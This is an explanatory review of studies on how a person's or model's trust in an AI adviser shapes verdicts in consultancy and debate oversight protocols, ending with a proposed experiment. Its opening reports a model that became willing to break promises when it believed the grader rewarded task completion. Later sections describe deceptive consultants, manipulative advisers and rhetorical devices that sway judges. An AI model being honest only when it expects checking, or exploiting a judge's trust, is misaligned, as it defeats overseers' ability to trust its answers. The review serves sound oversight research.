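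A more capable model may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in reinforcement learning. The researchers led some copies to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership wanted honesty, and led others to believe the reverse. The late version's willingness to break promises depended far more on this belief than the early version's did, and fell to 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by reporting false figures, gave a similar result. If a judge's trust lets dishonest answers earn full reward, such a model could learn to be honest only with judges it expects to check its answers.

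## Reading the experiments in which one AI advises a person

Studies in which a single AI advises a person come closer than the training experiments to showing how a judge's belief about the AI affects the verdict, though most address only part of the question. Some change people's beliefs about the adviser's honesty, others change their beliefs about its competence or the topic, and several don't change any beliefs.

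The experiments also differ in what they measure. Suppose the engineer accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and a warning about lying AIs lowers these figures to 60% and 20%. Her criterion has shifted, meaning she is less ready to accept any claim. If half the claims are true, she is right 70% of the time before and after the warning. If the warning had lowered only her acceptance of false claims, her sensitivity would have improved, and she would be right 80% of the time. A study that measures only how often people accept false claims would find the same drop in both cases.

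### Overruling a model that is usually right

In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The researchers told them that GPT-3.5 was right most of the time. Each person gave a first answer, questioned the model about it and then answered again. The researchers had already asked the model every question directly, and it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

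People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, below the 75% they would have scored by copying its direct answers. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave the model's answer by 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong. They could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they still became more confident in the wrong ones.

The participants scored lower than the model because they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. They ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's direct answer was wrong. Judging by their overall score, they ended up wrong in about 100 of the 576 cases where it was right. They were twice as likely to depart from a wrong answer as from a right one (38% against 18%), but right answers were three times as common.

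Not all of the 72 successes came from good judgement. In 20, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against an AI that lies consistently.

Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They scored 73% and the rest scored 69%, but the difference was not significant. They did better on the questions where the model was wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer, multiplying the odds they gave it by 2.9, compared with 5.0 for the rest, and this did not clearly depend on whether the model was right. That suggests a shift in criterion, but the researchers found no matching loss of accuracy where the model was right, so sensitivity may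 also have improved.

Everyone in this study heard the same description of the model, so the results can't show how much of the deference came from that description. The description was also about the model's competence, and nobody suggested to the participants that the model might be trying to mislead them.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer by GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

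The lists did not help. People with them scored 73% and people without them 74%. Those with lists moved less towards GPT-4's right answers but just as far towards its wrong ones, so the lists made them slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Subject experts who looked at the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

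Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Some treated a fruitless search as confirmation. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". A fruitless search is good evidence that an answer is right only if the search would probably have turned up an error had there been one.

This result is odd because, by Bayes' rule, checking answers should lower a careful judge's average confidence in the wrong ones. She will still sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, because a check can miss the flaw. If she starts at 75% and runs the 80/20 check from earlier, her confidence should average 53% for wrong answers and 82% for right ones.

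Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. But GPT-4 may have made its mistakes on questions where the easiest sources to find are also misleading, so even an unbiased reader could have become more confident. Ten other people who researched the same questions without AI also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 main participants, while two others scored 50% and 58%. This suggests that GPT-4's answers moved people's scores towards its own, although the group without AI was tiny and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random.

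In the second wave of the study, participants' confidence in wrong answers still rose, even though they earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. As in the first study, everyone had the same information about the model's competence.

### A good score without good judgement

Both studies followed up a more hopeful result from 2022, when Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with a language model outscored both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations to see how the people had achieved those scores.

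On factual exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people simply answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. If a person knows 30% of the answers and defers to a model that is right on 70% of the rest, the pair scores 79% without the person judging any of the model's arguments. The pair's advantage over the model alone disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

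The message counts alone don't prove this explanation, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also didn't appear in a second task, where people had five minutes to answer questions about a long story. They could not have known those answers beforehand, so the strategy would not have helped them.

The 2022 experiment did not vary what people believed about the model, and its overall score mixes what they already knew with their ability to judge what the model told them. To measure that ability, an experimenter has to report accuracy separately for the questions the model got right and the ones it got wrong, as the two later studies did.

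### Changing the belief and keeping the message

To isolate the effect of a belief about a message's source, researchers have to give everyone the same message and vary only its stated source. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) did this with 1,601 Americans, who read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on participants' attitudes or on how accurate they thought the message was.

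The label may have failed because it didn't suggest that the writer might be dishonest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this with 1,500 British adults, who all talked to the same chatbot as it argued for a policy. A control group saw no notice, a second group saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions. The instructions showed which side the chatbot would argue for, how it would persuade, and that it had been told to hide its goal.

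On a 100-point scale, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group and 13.1 points with the label alone, but by only 6.3 points when people could read the instructions. People learned almost nothing new from the label, since at least 98% in every group knew they were talking to an AI. From the instructions they learned about its motives, which is closer to giving them a prior belief about its honesty than anything in Recchia and colleagues' studies. People who had read the instructions also reported arguing back more in their minds.

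Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured attitudes to policies, which can't be scored as right or wrong, so we can't tell whether people rejected mainly the weak arguments or discounted good and bad ones alike. In an overseer, the first would improve sensitivity, while the second would only make the criterion more cautious.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) has the same limit. Participants took advice from a manipulative AI, with or without an interface that exposed its tactics. In the debriefing, those who had used the interface rated the advice as less accurate and were less inclined to rely on it than those who hadn't. Because the AI was manipulative in both groups, the study doesn't show whether people with the interface would still have trusted an honest AI.

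*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tested a warning about an AI's mistakes. In the experiment, 400 people solved logic problems and estimation tasks with an AI's advice. One version constantly displayed a disclaimer about relying on the AI, another highlighted words the AI was unsure of, and a third implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. The disclaimer concerned the AI's competence, and it mostly shifted people's criterion for accepting advice.

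Changing the format of the advice can have the same effect without any warning. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the adviser was right 75% of the time, and people who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. The format of the advice changed how often people followed it but not how well they told right advice from wrong. An experiment that compares a warning with no warning should therefore keep the format the same.

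Distrust could still help if it made people look at the evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who trusted an AI more followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43), and people who trusted it less used the underlying evidence slightly more. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The researchers measured trust but did not vary it, so people who checked the evidence may also have lost trust because of what they found.

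### Learning from an adviser's record

Telling people how accurate an adviser is directly shapes what they believe about its competence. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* in which people relied more on systems that researchers had described as more accurate. Those systems gave advice in fixed forms, such as a choice between two answers. Jones and colleagues knew of no study of persuasion by language models that had systematically varied the AI's stated or observed accuracy, so they varied the AI's track record.

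In the first experiment, 123 students discussed five science and logic questions with GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. For each student, the model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the student saw the right answer after each one. In the fifth, it argued against whatever the student had answered. It persuaded 95% of students when it had been right every time, 80% when it had been right half the time, and 61% when it had been wrong every time.

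The researchers then repeated the experiment with 128 other students and no feedback. The three figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so hearing four false arguments in a row did not make the students harder to persuade. This agrees with the simulations by Merdes and colleagues, in which judges could not identify a consistent liar just by listening to it. Students also had high trust in the AI from the start, before it had built a good record, and they followed it less only after feedback showed that it was wrong.

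The third experiment assigned feedback at random to 420 students and made the last question harder for the AI, which now had to talk each student out of the right answer they had been most confident about. With feedback, the AI succeeded 67% of the time after a good record and 21% after a bad one. Without feedback, it succeeded 38% of the time after a good record and 48% after a bad one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

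Because the AI was always wrong on that last question, the fall from 67% to 21% shows only that students became less willing to accept its answer. The first experiment is a better test of sensitivity because the AI's final answer was true for about half the students. Students accepted 76% of the true answers and 82% of the false ones, which was not a significant difference. Jones and colleagues found some evidence that students judged more carefully after a mixed record than after a uniformly bad one, but it appeared only in how much their confidence changed, and they advise caution about it.

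Students could sometimes recognise a false argument. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the AI had a track record, it persuaded them 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. The students felt sure about these first questions and least sure about the last ones. So what they knew, or thought they knew, probably affected how well they told true arguments from false ones more than their trust in the AI did. An overseer of a more capable AI will often be as unsure as the students were on the last questions.

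The students also failed to learn from feedback whether the AI was dishonest or just mistaken. After the first experiment, students whose AI had been wrong every time rated two explanations for its errors on a seven-point scale. They gave 5.7 to honest error and 5.9 to an instruction to mislead, which was the true explanation. The distinction matters to the engineer because a mistaken AI may be wrong about any program, whereas a dishonest one is wrong where it has something to gain.

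### Assuming honesty by default

Research on how people judge human speakers is much older and deals directly with honesty. Levine's truth-default theory, set out in *Deception and Deception Detection*, is that people presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. In experiments, people judge more than half of statements to be honest, however many actually are. They recognise truths better than lies, and their average accuracy across studies is just under 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

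*Detecting children's true and false denials of wrongdoing* (Domagalski, Gongola and colleagues, 2020) shows how people's verdicts change when their prior belief about honesty changes. People watched four videos of children who denied that a toy had broken. Two of the children were lying. In the first study, 285 people correctly judged 62% of the true denials and 43% of the false ones. In the second, the researchers told 410 other people that two of the four children were lying, and reminded them after each video. Accuracy fell to slightly below half on the true denials and rose to slightly above half on the false ones. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

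The information removed the tendency to believe the children without making anyone better at spotting the liars. The two groups took part in separate studies, so other differences between them could have contributed. But *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) reports the same pattern from experiments that warned people about possible deception. Similarly, *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reviews evidence that people who are generally more trusting believe more statements but are no better or worse at detecting lies.

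Suspicion might even make people worse at telling lies from truths. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, people the researchers had made distrustful judged truth-tellers to be more deceitful than liars. The researchers suggest this happened because distrust makes people rely on false signs of lying, such as looking away. Levine objects that such signs have almost no connection with lying, so relying on them should push accuracy towards chance, not far below it. He thinks an unusual set of speakers is a more likely cause. Stel and van Dijk (2021) defend the finding in *Response*. Levine's objection seems strong, but neither side's evidence suggests that distrust alone makes people better at telling lies from truths.

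Since people are better at recognising truths than lies, their score depends on how many of each they hear. Levine and Hee Sun Park put this into a formula:

overall accuracy = accuracy on truths × share of truths + accuracy on lies × share of lies.

*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues) confirmed the straight-line relation in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. The relation held both for judges who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched.

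The formula also applies when advice is right or wrong but nobody is lying. The table shows its predictions of how the judges in Domagalski and colleagues' first study and the people in Recchia and colleagues' first study would score if the share of true statements changed but their behaviour did not.

| Share of statements that are true | Judges of the children | People advised by GPT-3.5 | Someone who accepts everything |
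|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 42% | 10% |
| 50% | 53% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 57% | 71% | 75% |
| 95% | 61% | 80% | 95% |

The people advised by GPT-3.5 would beat blind acceptance only if the model were right less than about two thirds of the time. An oversight protocol can therefore look helpful with a weak model and harmful with a strong one, even if people are equally good at catching both models' errors. Blind acceptance would never catch a lie, however high it scored. Consultancy experiments that assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time correspond to the 50% row, so their scores can't be compared directly with those from experiments where the adviser chooses its own answer.

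Levine argues that people detect lies much better when they can check what a speaker says against facts or use their knowledge of the situation. Outside the laboratory, they usually discover a lie later, from evidence or a confession. Levine also describes a "probing effect", in which people who hear a speaker being questioned are more likely to believe the speaker but no more accurate, unless the questions are designed to draw out useful information. If this carries over to AI, routine questions could reassure an overseer who reads a transcript of a consultancy.

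Suspicion may also have less effect on more polished statements. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* found that giving readers a reason to think a speaker might lie lowered their belief in lower-quality statements but not in high-quality ones. (CBCA, or criteria-based content analysis, is a method for scoring statement quality.) Language models write fluent, detailed statements, so a warning about their motives might lower belief less than the same warning about a person would, although this study did not test AI advice.

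AI judges have these problems too. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) found that language models, even reasoning models, judged statements to be true more often than people do. Several, including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, were good at recognising true statements but poor at recognising deceptive ones.

Telling a model how common deception is may shift its criterion too far. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, a task that tests a topic prior rather than trust in an adviser. In 42 of 72 comparisons, raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% made the model more willing to answer "AI", while its ability to tell the texts apart stayed roughly the same. In 24 others, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text whatever the stated share. Models in five of the six families gave the stated share too little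 weight before the training that turns a language model into an assistant, and too much weight afterwards. An experimenter who tells an AI judge that half of all advisers lie therefore can't assume that the judge will use 50% as its honesty prior.

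## Reading the experiments in which two AIs debate

Any comparison of debate with consultancy depends partly on how well judges handle a single adviser who may be arguing for a false answer. How well they handle it depends on how much they trust the adviser.

### The first three comparisons

Michael and colleagues had 19 people, most of them experienced competitive debaters, serve as both arguers and judges. The judges were right in 84% of the human debates and 74% of the consultancies. Because the participants played both parts, they presumably knew that a consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Consultants with the wrong answer still deceived judges 40% of the time.

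When GPT-4 replaced the human arguers, judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, which is no real difference. In consultancy, they were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied badly, and that judges who caught it lying could tell which answer it had been assigned. When the consultant is truthful, judges have no lie to catch, so they may continue to doubt it.

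Assuming consultants argued for true and false answers equally often, judges accepted about 88% of the human consultants' true answers and 40% of their false ones, compared with 74% and 13% for GPT-4. Judges believed the human consultants more often whether or not the answer was true. That could reflect distrust of AI or GPT-4's weaker arguments, since it quoted less than half as much of the story per round.

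*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories and a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument so that the researchers could use the most persuasive one. The 21 human judges were right 88% of the time in debate, 78% in consultancy and 60% with no help. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time, respectively. More persuasive consultants made the model judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate.

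The paper assumes that the judge doesn't know the consultant's intention, and has the consultant argue for the wrong answer in half of the consultancies. The human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies. Even if all of these errors occurred when the consultant was arguing for the wrong answer, the judges sided with such consultants at most about 44% of the time.

Khan and colleagues read the transcript for every error by a human judge. In 14% of the mistaken consultancies, they found that the judge had been too trusting and gone along with the consultant without plausible evidence. In 74%, the judge had failed to get the consultant to reveal the key evidence. Trust matters in this larger group too, because when questioning turns up nothing damaging, the judge has to decide whether nothing damaging exists or the consultant is hiding it. Her decision depends largely on how honest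 she already believed the consultant to be.

The judges also differed far more from one another when the consultant was wrong than when it was right or when they judged debates. We would expect this if some judges started out more trusting than others, but they may just have differed in how well they asked questions.

In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues tested model judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. Debate beat consultancy on all nine when the consultant had an equal chance of being assigned the correct or incorrect answer. However, on questions without a source text hidden from the judge, debate was little or no better than letting a weaker judge answer alone. The researchers told the judge that the consultant "argues for the correct or incorrect answer" but didn't say how likely each was, so each judge model had to rely on its own prior about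 the consultant's honesty.

### How a coin toss punishes trust

Levine and Park's formula implies that a judge who believes everything scores 50% when a coin flip decides which side the consultant argues, but would have scored 75% with the adviser in Recchia and colleagues' experiments. Someone who has learned from everyday use that AI models are usually right will bring that expectation to consultancy, where it is wrong because the coin flip assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

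In a debate with assigned sides, the judge's prior belief about the AI's honesty doesn't affect her starting odds. So the accuracy gap between debate and consultancy has two parts: the accuracy the opponent adds, and the accuracy lost to misplaced trust when the judge hears no opponent. Khan and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the second part. If none of the judges they considered too trusting had made a mistake, accuracy in consultancy would have been about 3 points higher (14% of 22%), which is a third of the gap. The true share could be larger, because trust may also have contributed to the errors over hidden evidence.

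When the AI picks its own side, judges benefit from trusting it. The judges who accepted 88% of true answers and 40% of false ones would score about 84% if they behaved the same way with an adviser that was right 84% of the time. They would score about the same by believing everything, because they would lose about as much by rejecting right answers as they would gain by catching 60% of the wrong ones.

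In Kenton and colleagues' tests, the consultant chose the right answer on 88% of questions with a source text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. The judges found it about equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not. In open debate, they followed the AI's choice less often, and did slightly worse when it was right but much better when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues consider the improvement on wrong choices more important for training.

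Judges also did worse against wrong consultants in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. Trust can't explain this, since the judges couldn't tell which kind of session they were in. Kenton and colleagues think the questions a model gets wrong on its own are harder than average. If so, experiments with assigned sides overstate how easily judges would catch an AI's own mistakes.

### People with opposing beliefs about COVID-19

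Michael and colleagues warned that they had not tested judges with strong opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested such judges, 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. They judged claims about the disease, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, before and after three rounds with one or two copies of GPT-4o that cited scientific sources.

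Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% across 448 debates and fell from 61% to 60% across 448 consultancies. Both the mainstream group and the sceptics gained 7 points from debate. In consultancy, the mainstream group's accuracy fell from 63% to 56%, while the sceptics' rose from 59% to 64%. The mainstream group ended up 15 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and the sceptics 5 points more accurate, though the sceptics' 5-point difference could be due to chance.

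The paper reports consultancy results separately for consultants who agreed with the judge's first answer and those who disagreed. Combining the two sets of results shows how often each group of judges sided with the consultant.

| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Sided with a right consultant | Sided with a wrong consultant | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 86% | 71% | 56% | 71% |
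| Sceptical | 82% | 53% | 64% | 69% |

Judges abandoned their first answer in about 60% of the sessions in which the consultant opposed it, which is evidence against the paper's suggestion that a consultant who disagreed with the judge often provoked resistance. When a consultant who was wrong challenged a right answer, mainstream judges gave it up 61% of the time and sceptics 39%.

The groups started out almost equally accurate about the specific claims, so their opinions about those claims don't explain this difference well. A general difference in trust might explain it, since people who doubt the scientific mainstream may also doubt an AI that cites scientific papers. If so, the sceptics' lower trust kept them from accepting many false answers and led them to reject only a few true ones. This remains a guess, because the researchers grouped people by their views of the disease, not their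 views of AI.

Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debates and 23% of consultancies. When judges were wrong both before and after, their confidence rose by about 20 points on a 100-point scale in consultancies, but by only 10 points in debates.

### People who start from a false premise

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose less familiar subjects so that people would have weaker opinions. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on ten scientific and technological developments. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft, and then between two specific statements that followed from these, for example that the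 United States in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or that it only paid for research into them. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same specific question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched to the right answer and four to the wrong one. Among the 80 who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, as 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Average confidence nevertheless rose more in consultancy, from 57 to 73 points, than in debate, where it rose from 58 to 68.

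The two groups started 10 points apart, and their final scores differ by only 9 points, which could be chance with so few people. The switches are better evidence for debate than the final scores.

Among the 45 people in the debate group who began with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. This was the largest gain, but it left them below the 50% expected from guessing, so on average the debate weakened their false belief without replacing it with the true one. Among the 47 who began with the true belief, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%. Debate narrowed the gap between the two groups from 42 points to 26, but the remaining gap means that people's prior beliefs about the topic still decided many verdicts after both sides had argued.

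Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. They scored 58%, which was not clearly better than guessing. People who answered the question under debate scored almost the same, and Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the true difference between the groups could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other.

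The debaters did not know what the judges believed, so the experiment doesn't show what an AI could achieve by tailoring its case to the judge. The debaters argued simultaneously because a 2025 study by several of the same researchers had found that speaking in turn could bias a judge towards the second speaker. That study used questions of opinion and found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. If this holds for questions of fact, assigning sides gives an advantage to the debater whose side the model believes, which helps the judge only when the model is right.

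### Whether a jury corrects its members

Carro and colleagues also formed juries of three by grouping people who had read the same debate and counting the verdicts they had already given. The 72 juries were right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it. Giving confident members more weight raised these figures to 46% and 65%.

Most of this rise comes from the debate rather than the voting. If three independent judges are each right 58% of the time, their majority is right about 62% of the time. Voting also exaggerates the gain, because it lowers the starting score of a group whose members are right less than half the time.

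The jurors' beliefs mattered much more than how their votes were counted. After the debate, juries were right 83% of the time when most members had begun with the true general belief, and 42% of the time when most had begun with the false one. We should expect a shared prior belief about an AI's honesty to affect verdicts in the same way.

Discussion did not help either. The 127 people who discussed the debate in groups of two to four were right 63% of the time after reading it and 62% after discussing it. Others discussed the question with two AI models, and their accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could be chance.

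Khan and colleagues had more success with voting. When they combined up to six human verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Their judges were usually right to begin with and had no prior opinion about the stories, so they had less reason to make the same mistakes.

Juries of AI models were worse at resisting a shared error. Carro and colleagues gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief about the subject of the debate and others a false one, and had them discuss the debate in juries of three. Copies in the minority often gave in to the majority. Those with the true belief gave up a right answer 26% of the time, while those with the false belief accepted the right answer 18% of the time. Requiring the juries to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%.

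Panels of seven copies did no better than panels of three. Discussion did raise accuracy, from 58% to 64%, in panels of seven that mixed different models and gave them different personal backgrounds. We can't tell which kind of variety helped, because the researchers changed both at once.

### Devices that make a debater more convincing

A judge can also form an opinion of a particular debater from the way it argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four rhetorical devices: repeating an early framing of the case, using fallacies, using jargon and writing longer speeches. In debates about four detective stories, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's later speeches to include a device and left the other side's unchanged. Each device helped the culprit's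 accuser in some debates and the innocent suspect's accuser in others, so its effect can be separated from the effect of being right.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, a device moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a plausible range of 3 to 14 points. Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7 to 11 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one of them.

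The researchers tried each rewritten debate on six AI models and generated a new one unless the device won over at least one model and put off none. The 8.6-point gain therefore applies to devices that had already worked on an AI judge, and a debater who used jargon without such a test might gain less. Training also favors arguments that work on the judge, so a trained debater might well gain as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn these particular devices in training.

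Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side that was using a device. Those participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. Recognising the device may have led them to discount the debater. But participants were asked to identify the side after they gave their verdicts, and those who had already decided against a debater may have been more inclined to call it biased.

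Judges were right 63% of the time when the AI accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. However, each story was always debated in the same order, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the first pair may have been easier.

Participants who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who did not. This fits the idea that judges do better when they rely on facts rather than a speaker's manner, but it isn't proof, because people who followed the case better may also have been more likely to mention the physical evidence.

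### Model judges with beliefs of their own

Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 judges a belief by writing it into their instructions, and the judges followed it closely. Before the debate, judges with a true general belief were right about the specific statements 91% of the time, and those with a false one were right 13% of the time. Debate widened the gap, moving these figures to 93% and 8%. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 92% to 75% for judges with a true belief and raised it from 11% to 21% for those with a false one.

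Perhaps this happened because a debate always includes a debater who agrees with the judge. A judge with a firm belief can follow that debater and ignore the other, whereas in half of consultancies the only argument she hears is against her belief. The people in the same study did not behave this way, and not all the models did either. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved from 4% to 20% after debate.

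Carro and colleagues caution that they told the model both to stay in character and to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction, so these results are weak evidence about how hard it is to correct a belief the model really holds.

When the AI judges had no assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which may be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. The researchers point out that the models had probably seen the facts in training, so they had less to learn than Khan and colleagues' judges, who could not see the story. In the COVID-19 study, giving AI judges human-like backgrounds and beliefs raised their accuracy in debate from 70% to 79%.

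Khan and colleagues told AI judges to believe only quotations that software had confirmed, but the judges sometimes gave weight to unconfirmed ones anyway. A judge therefore won't necessarily follow an instruction about honesty.

A judge can also fail to use an objection that it should believe. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates on logic puzzles that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's case. The judge may not have understood the objection, or may have given it too little weight.

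### From beliefs about the topic to beliefs about the AI

None of these studies gave some judges reason to think the AI honest and others reason to think it dishonest. The two that examined people's prior beliefs looked only at beliefs about the debate topic. To see how far the results apply to beliefs about the AI's honesty, we have to separate how such a belief changes the judge's starting odds from how it changes the weight she gives to what a debater says.

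If a judge knows that an AI chose its own answer and is 80% sure the AI is honest when it is in fact lying, she is in much the same position as someone who is 80% sure of a false claim. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that debate can partly correct such a belief. The correction is probably smaller when the judge trusts a lying AI, because her trust also makes her doubt the AI that objects, whereas a mistaken belief about supersonic aircraft doesn't by itself discredit either debater.

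When a coin assigns the sides, the overseer's belief about the debaters' honesty affects only how much weight she gives to unverified statements. Studies of judges' prior beliefs about the topic don't measure this effect, which can be large. Suppose that the engineer's program is faulty but she thinks it 80% likely to be correct. Bob quotes a line that is four times as probable in a faulty program, and makes an unverified statement that would be equally strong evidence if she could take his word for it. After this same debate, she ends up 75% sure that the program is faulty if she thinks debaters are sincere 90% of the time, but only 52% sure if she thinks they are sincere 10% of the time.

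The best evidence on the weight of testimony comes from a test in which Khan and colleagues gave a model judge only the quotations, only the arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with the quotations alone and least accurate with the arguments alone, in both debate and consultancy. On those questions, a judge would have done better by ignoring the arguments and reading only the quotations. But on a question with no source text to quote, a judge who ignored the arguments would have only her topic prior.

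A judge's prior about the topic may also affect her verdict partly by changing how much she trusts each debater. In Thaler's experiment on political messages, people trusted a source more when it told them what they would like to believe. A judge who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist may therefore keep her opinion because she started too far from the truth, or because she thought the debater who told her otherwise was lying. Her answer and her confidence would look the same in both cases. She needs more evidence in the first case, but in the second she needs evidence she can check without trusting the debater.

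## Measuring the bias in a protocol and reducing it

An overseer can test by experiment how much trust in the AI affects her judges' verdicts. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, and complain that researchers have barely examined the judgements that training depends on.

### A test that varies only trust

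The experiment starts from finished transcripts on questions with known answers, half defending a true claim and half a false one. Judges read these instead of talking to the AI, because trusting and suspicious judges would ask different questions and so end up with different evidence. The procedure could run as follows:

1. Ask each judge how likely each claim is to be true, before saying anything about the AI.
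2. Tell the judge how often the AI is honest, choosing the figure at random from 30%, 50% and 70%.
3. Ask how likely the judge now thinks it is that the AI is honest, to find out whether the figure had any effect.
4. Assign the judge at random to a protocol: a single adviser that chose its answer, a proposer and a critic, or a debate with assigned sides.
5. Show the transcripts, and record each verdict, the judge's confidence and which quotations the judge opened.

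Researchers can give judges different figures for a model's honesty without lying. With a single adviser, each judge can rule on 20 claims, of which 6, 10 or 14 are true, and be told the matching rate. The first ten claims, five true and five false, are the same for every judge, and only the verdicts on these count towards the results. The other ten bring the total to the stated rate. In a debate with assigned sides, one debater defends the false answer however honest the model is, so the figure has to describe the model's record when it chose its own answers. Researchers can vary this figure truthfully by taking the record from an easier or harder set of past questions.

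If the earlier calculations are right, the stated figure should change verdicts considerably with a single adviser. In a debate with assigned sides, it should matter only when the outcome depends on statements the judge can't verify. If it also changes verdicts when the judge could have read the faulty line, the protocol has a problem not covered by the calculations.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* describes two further conditions worth adding. In one, the judge answers without any arguments, and in the other, the debaters give only opening statements. The second would show whether rebuttals reduce the effect of trust or whether opening statements alone are enough to reduce it.

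The test needs about 390 independent verdicts on false claims from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of false claims accepted. Verdicts from the same person are not independent, so more are needed if each person gives several. Carro and colleagues had each person judge a single debate, which stops one debate from affecting the next but requires more people.

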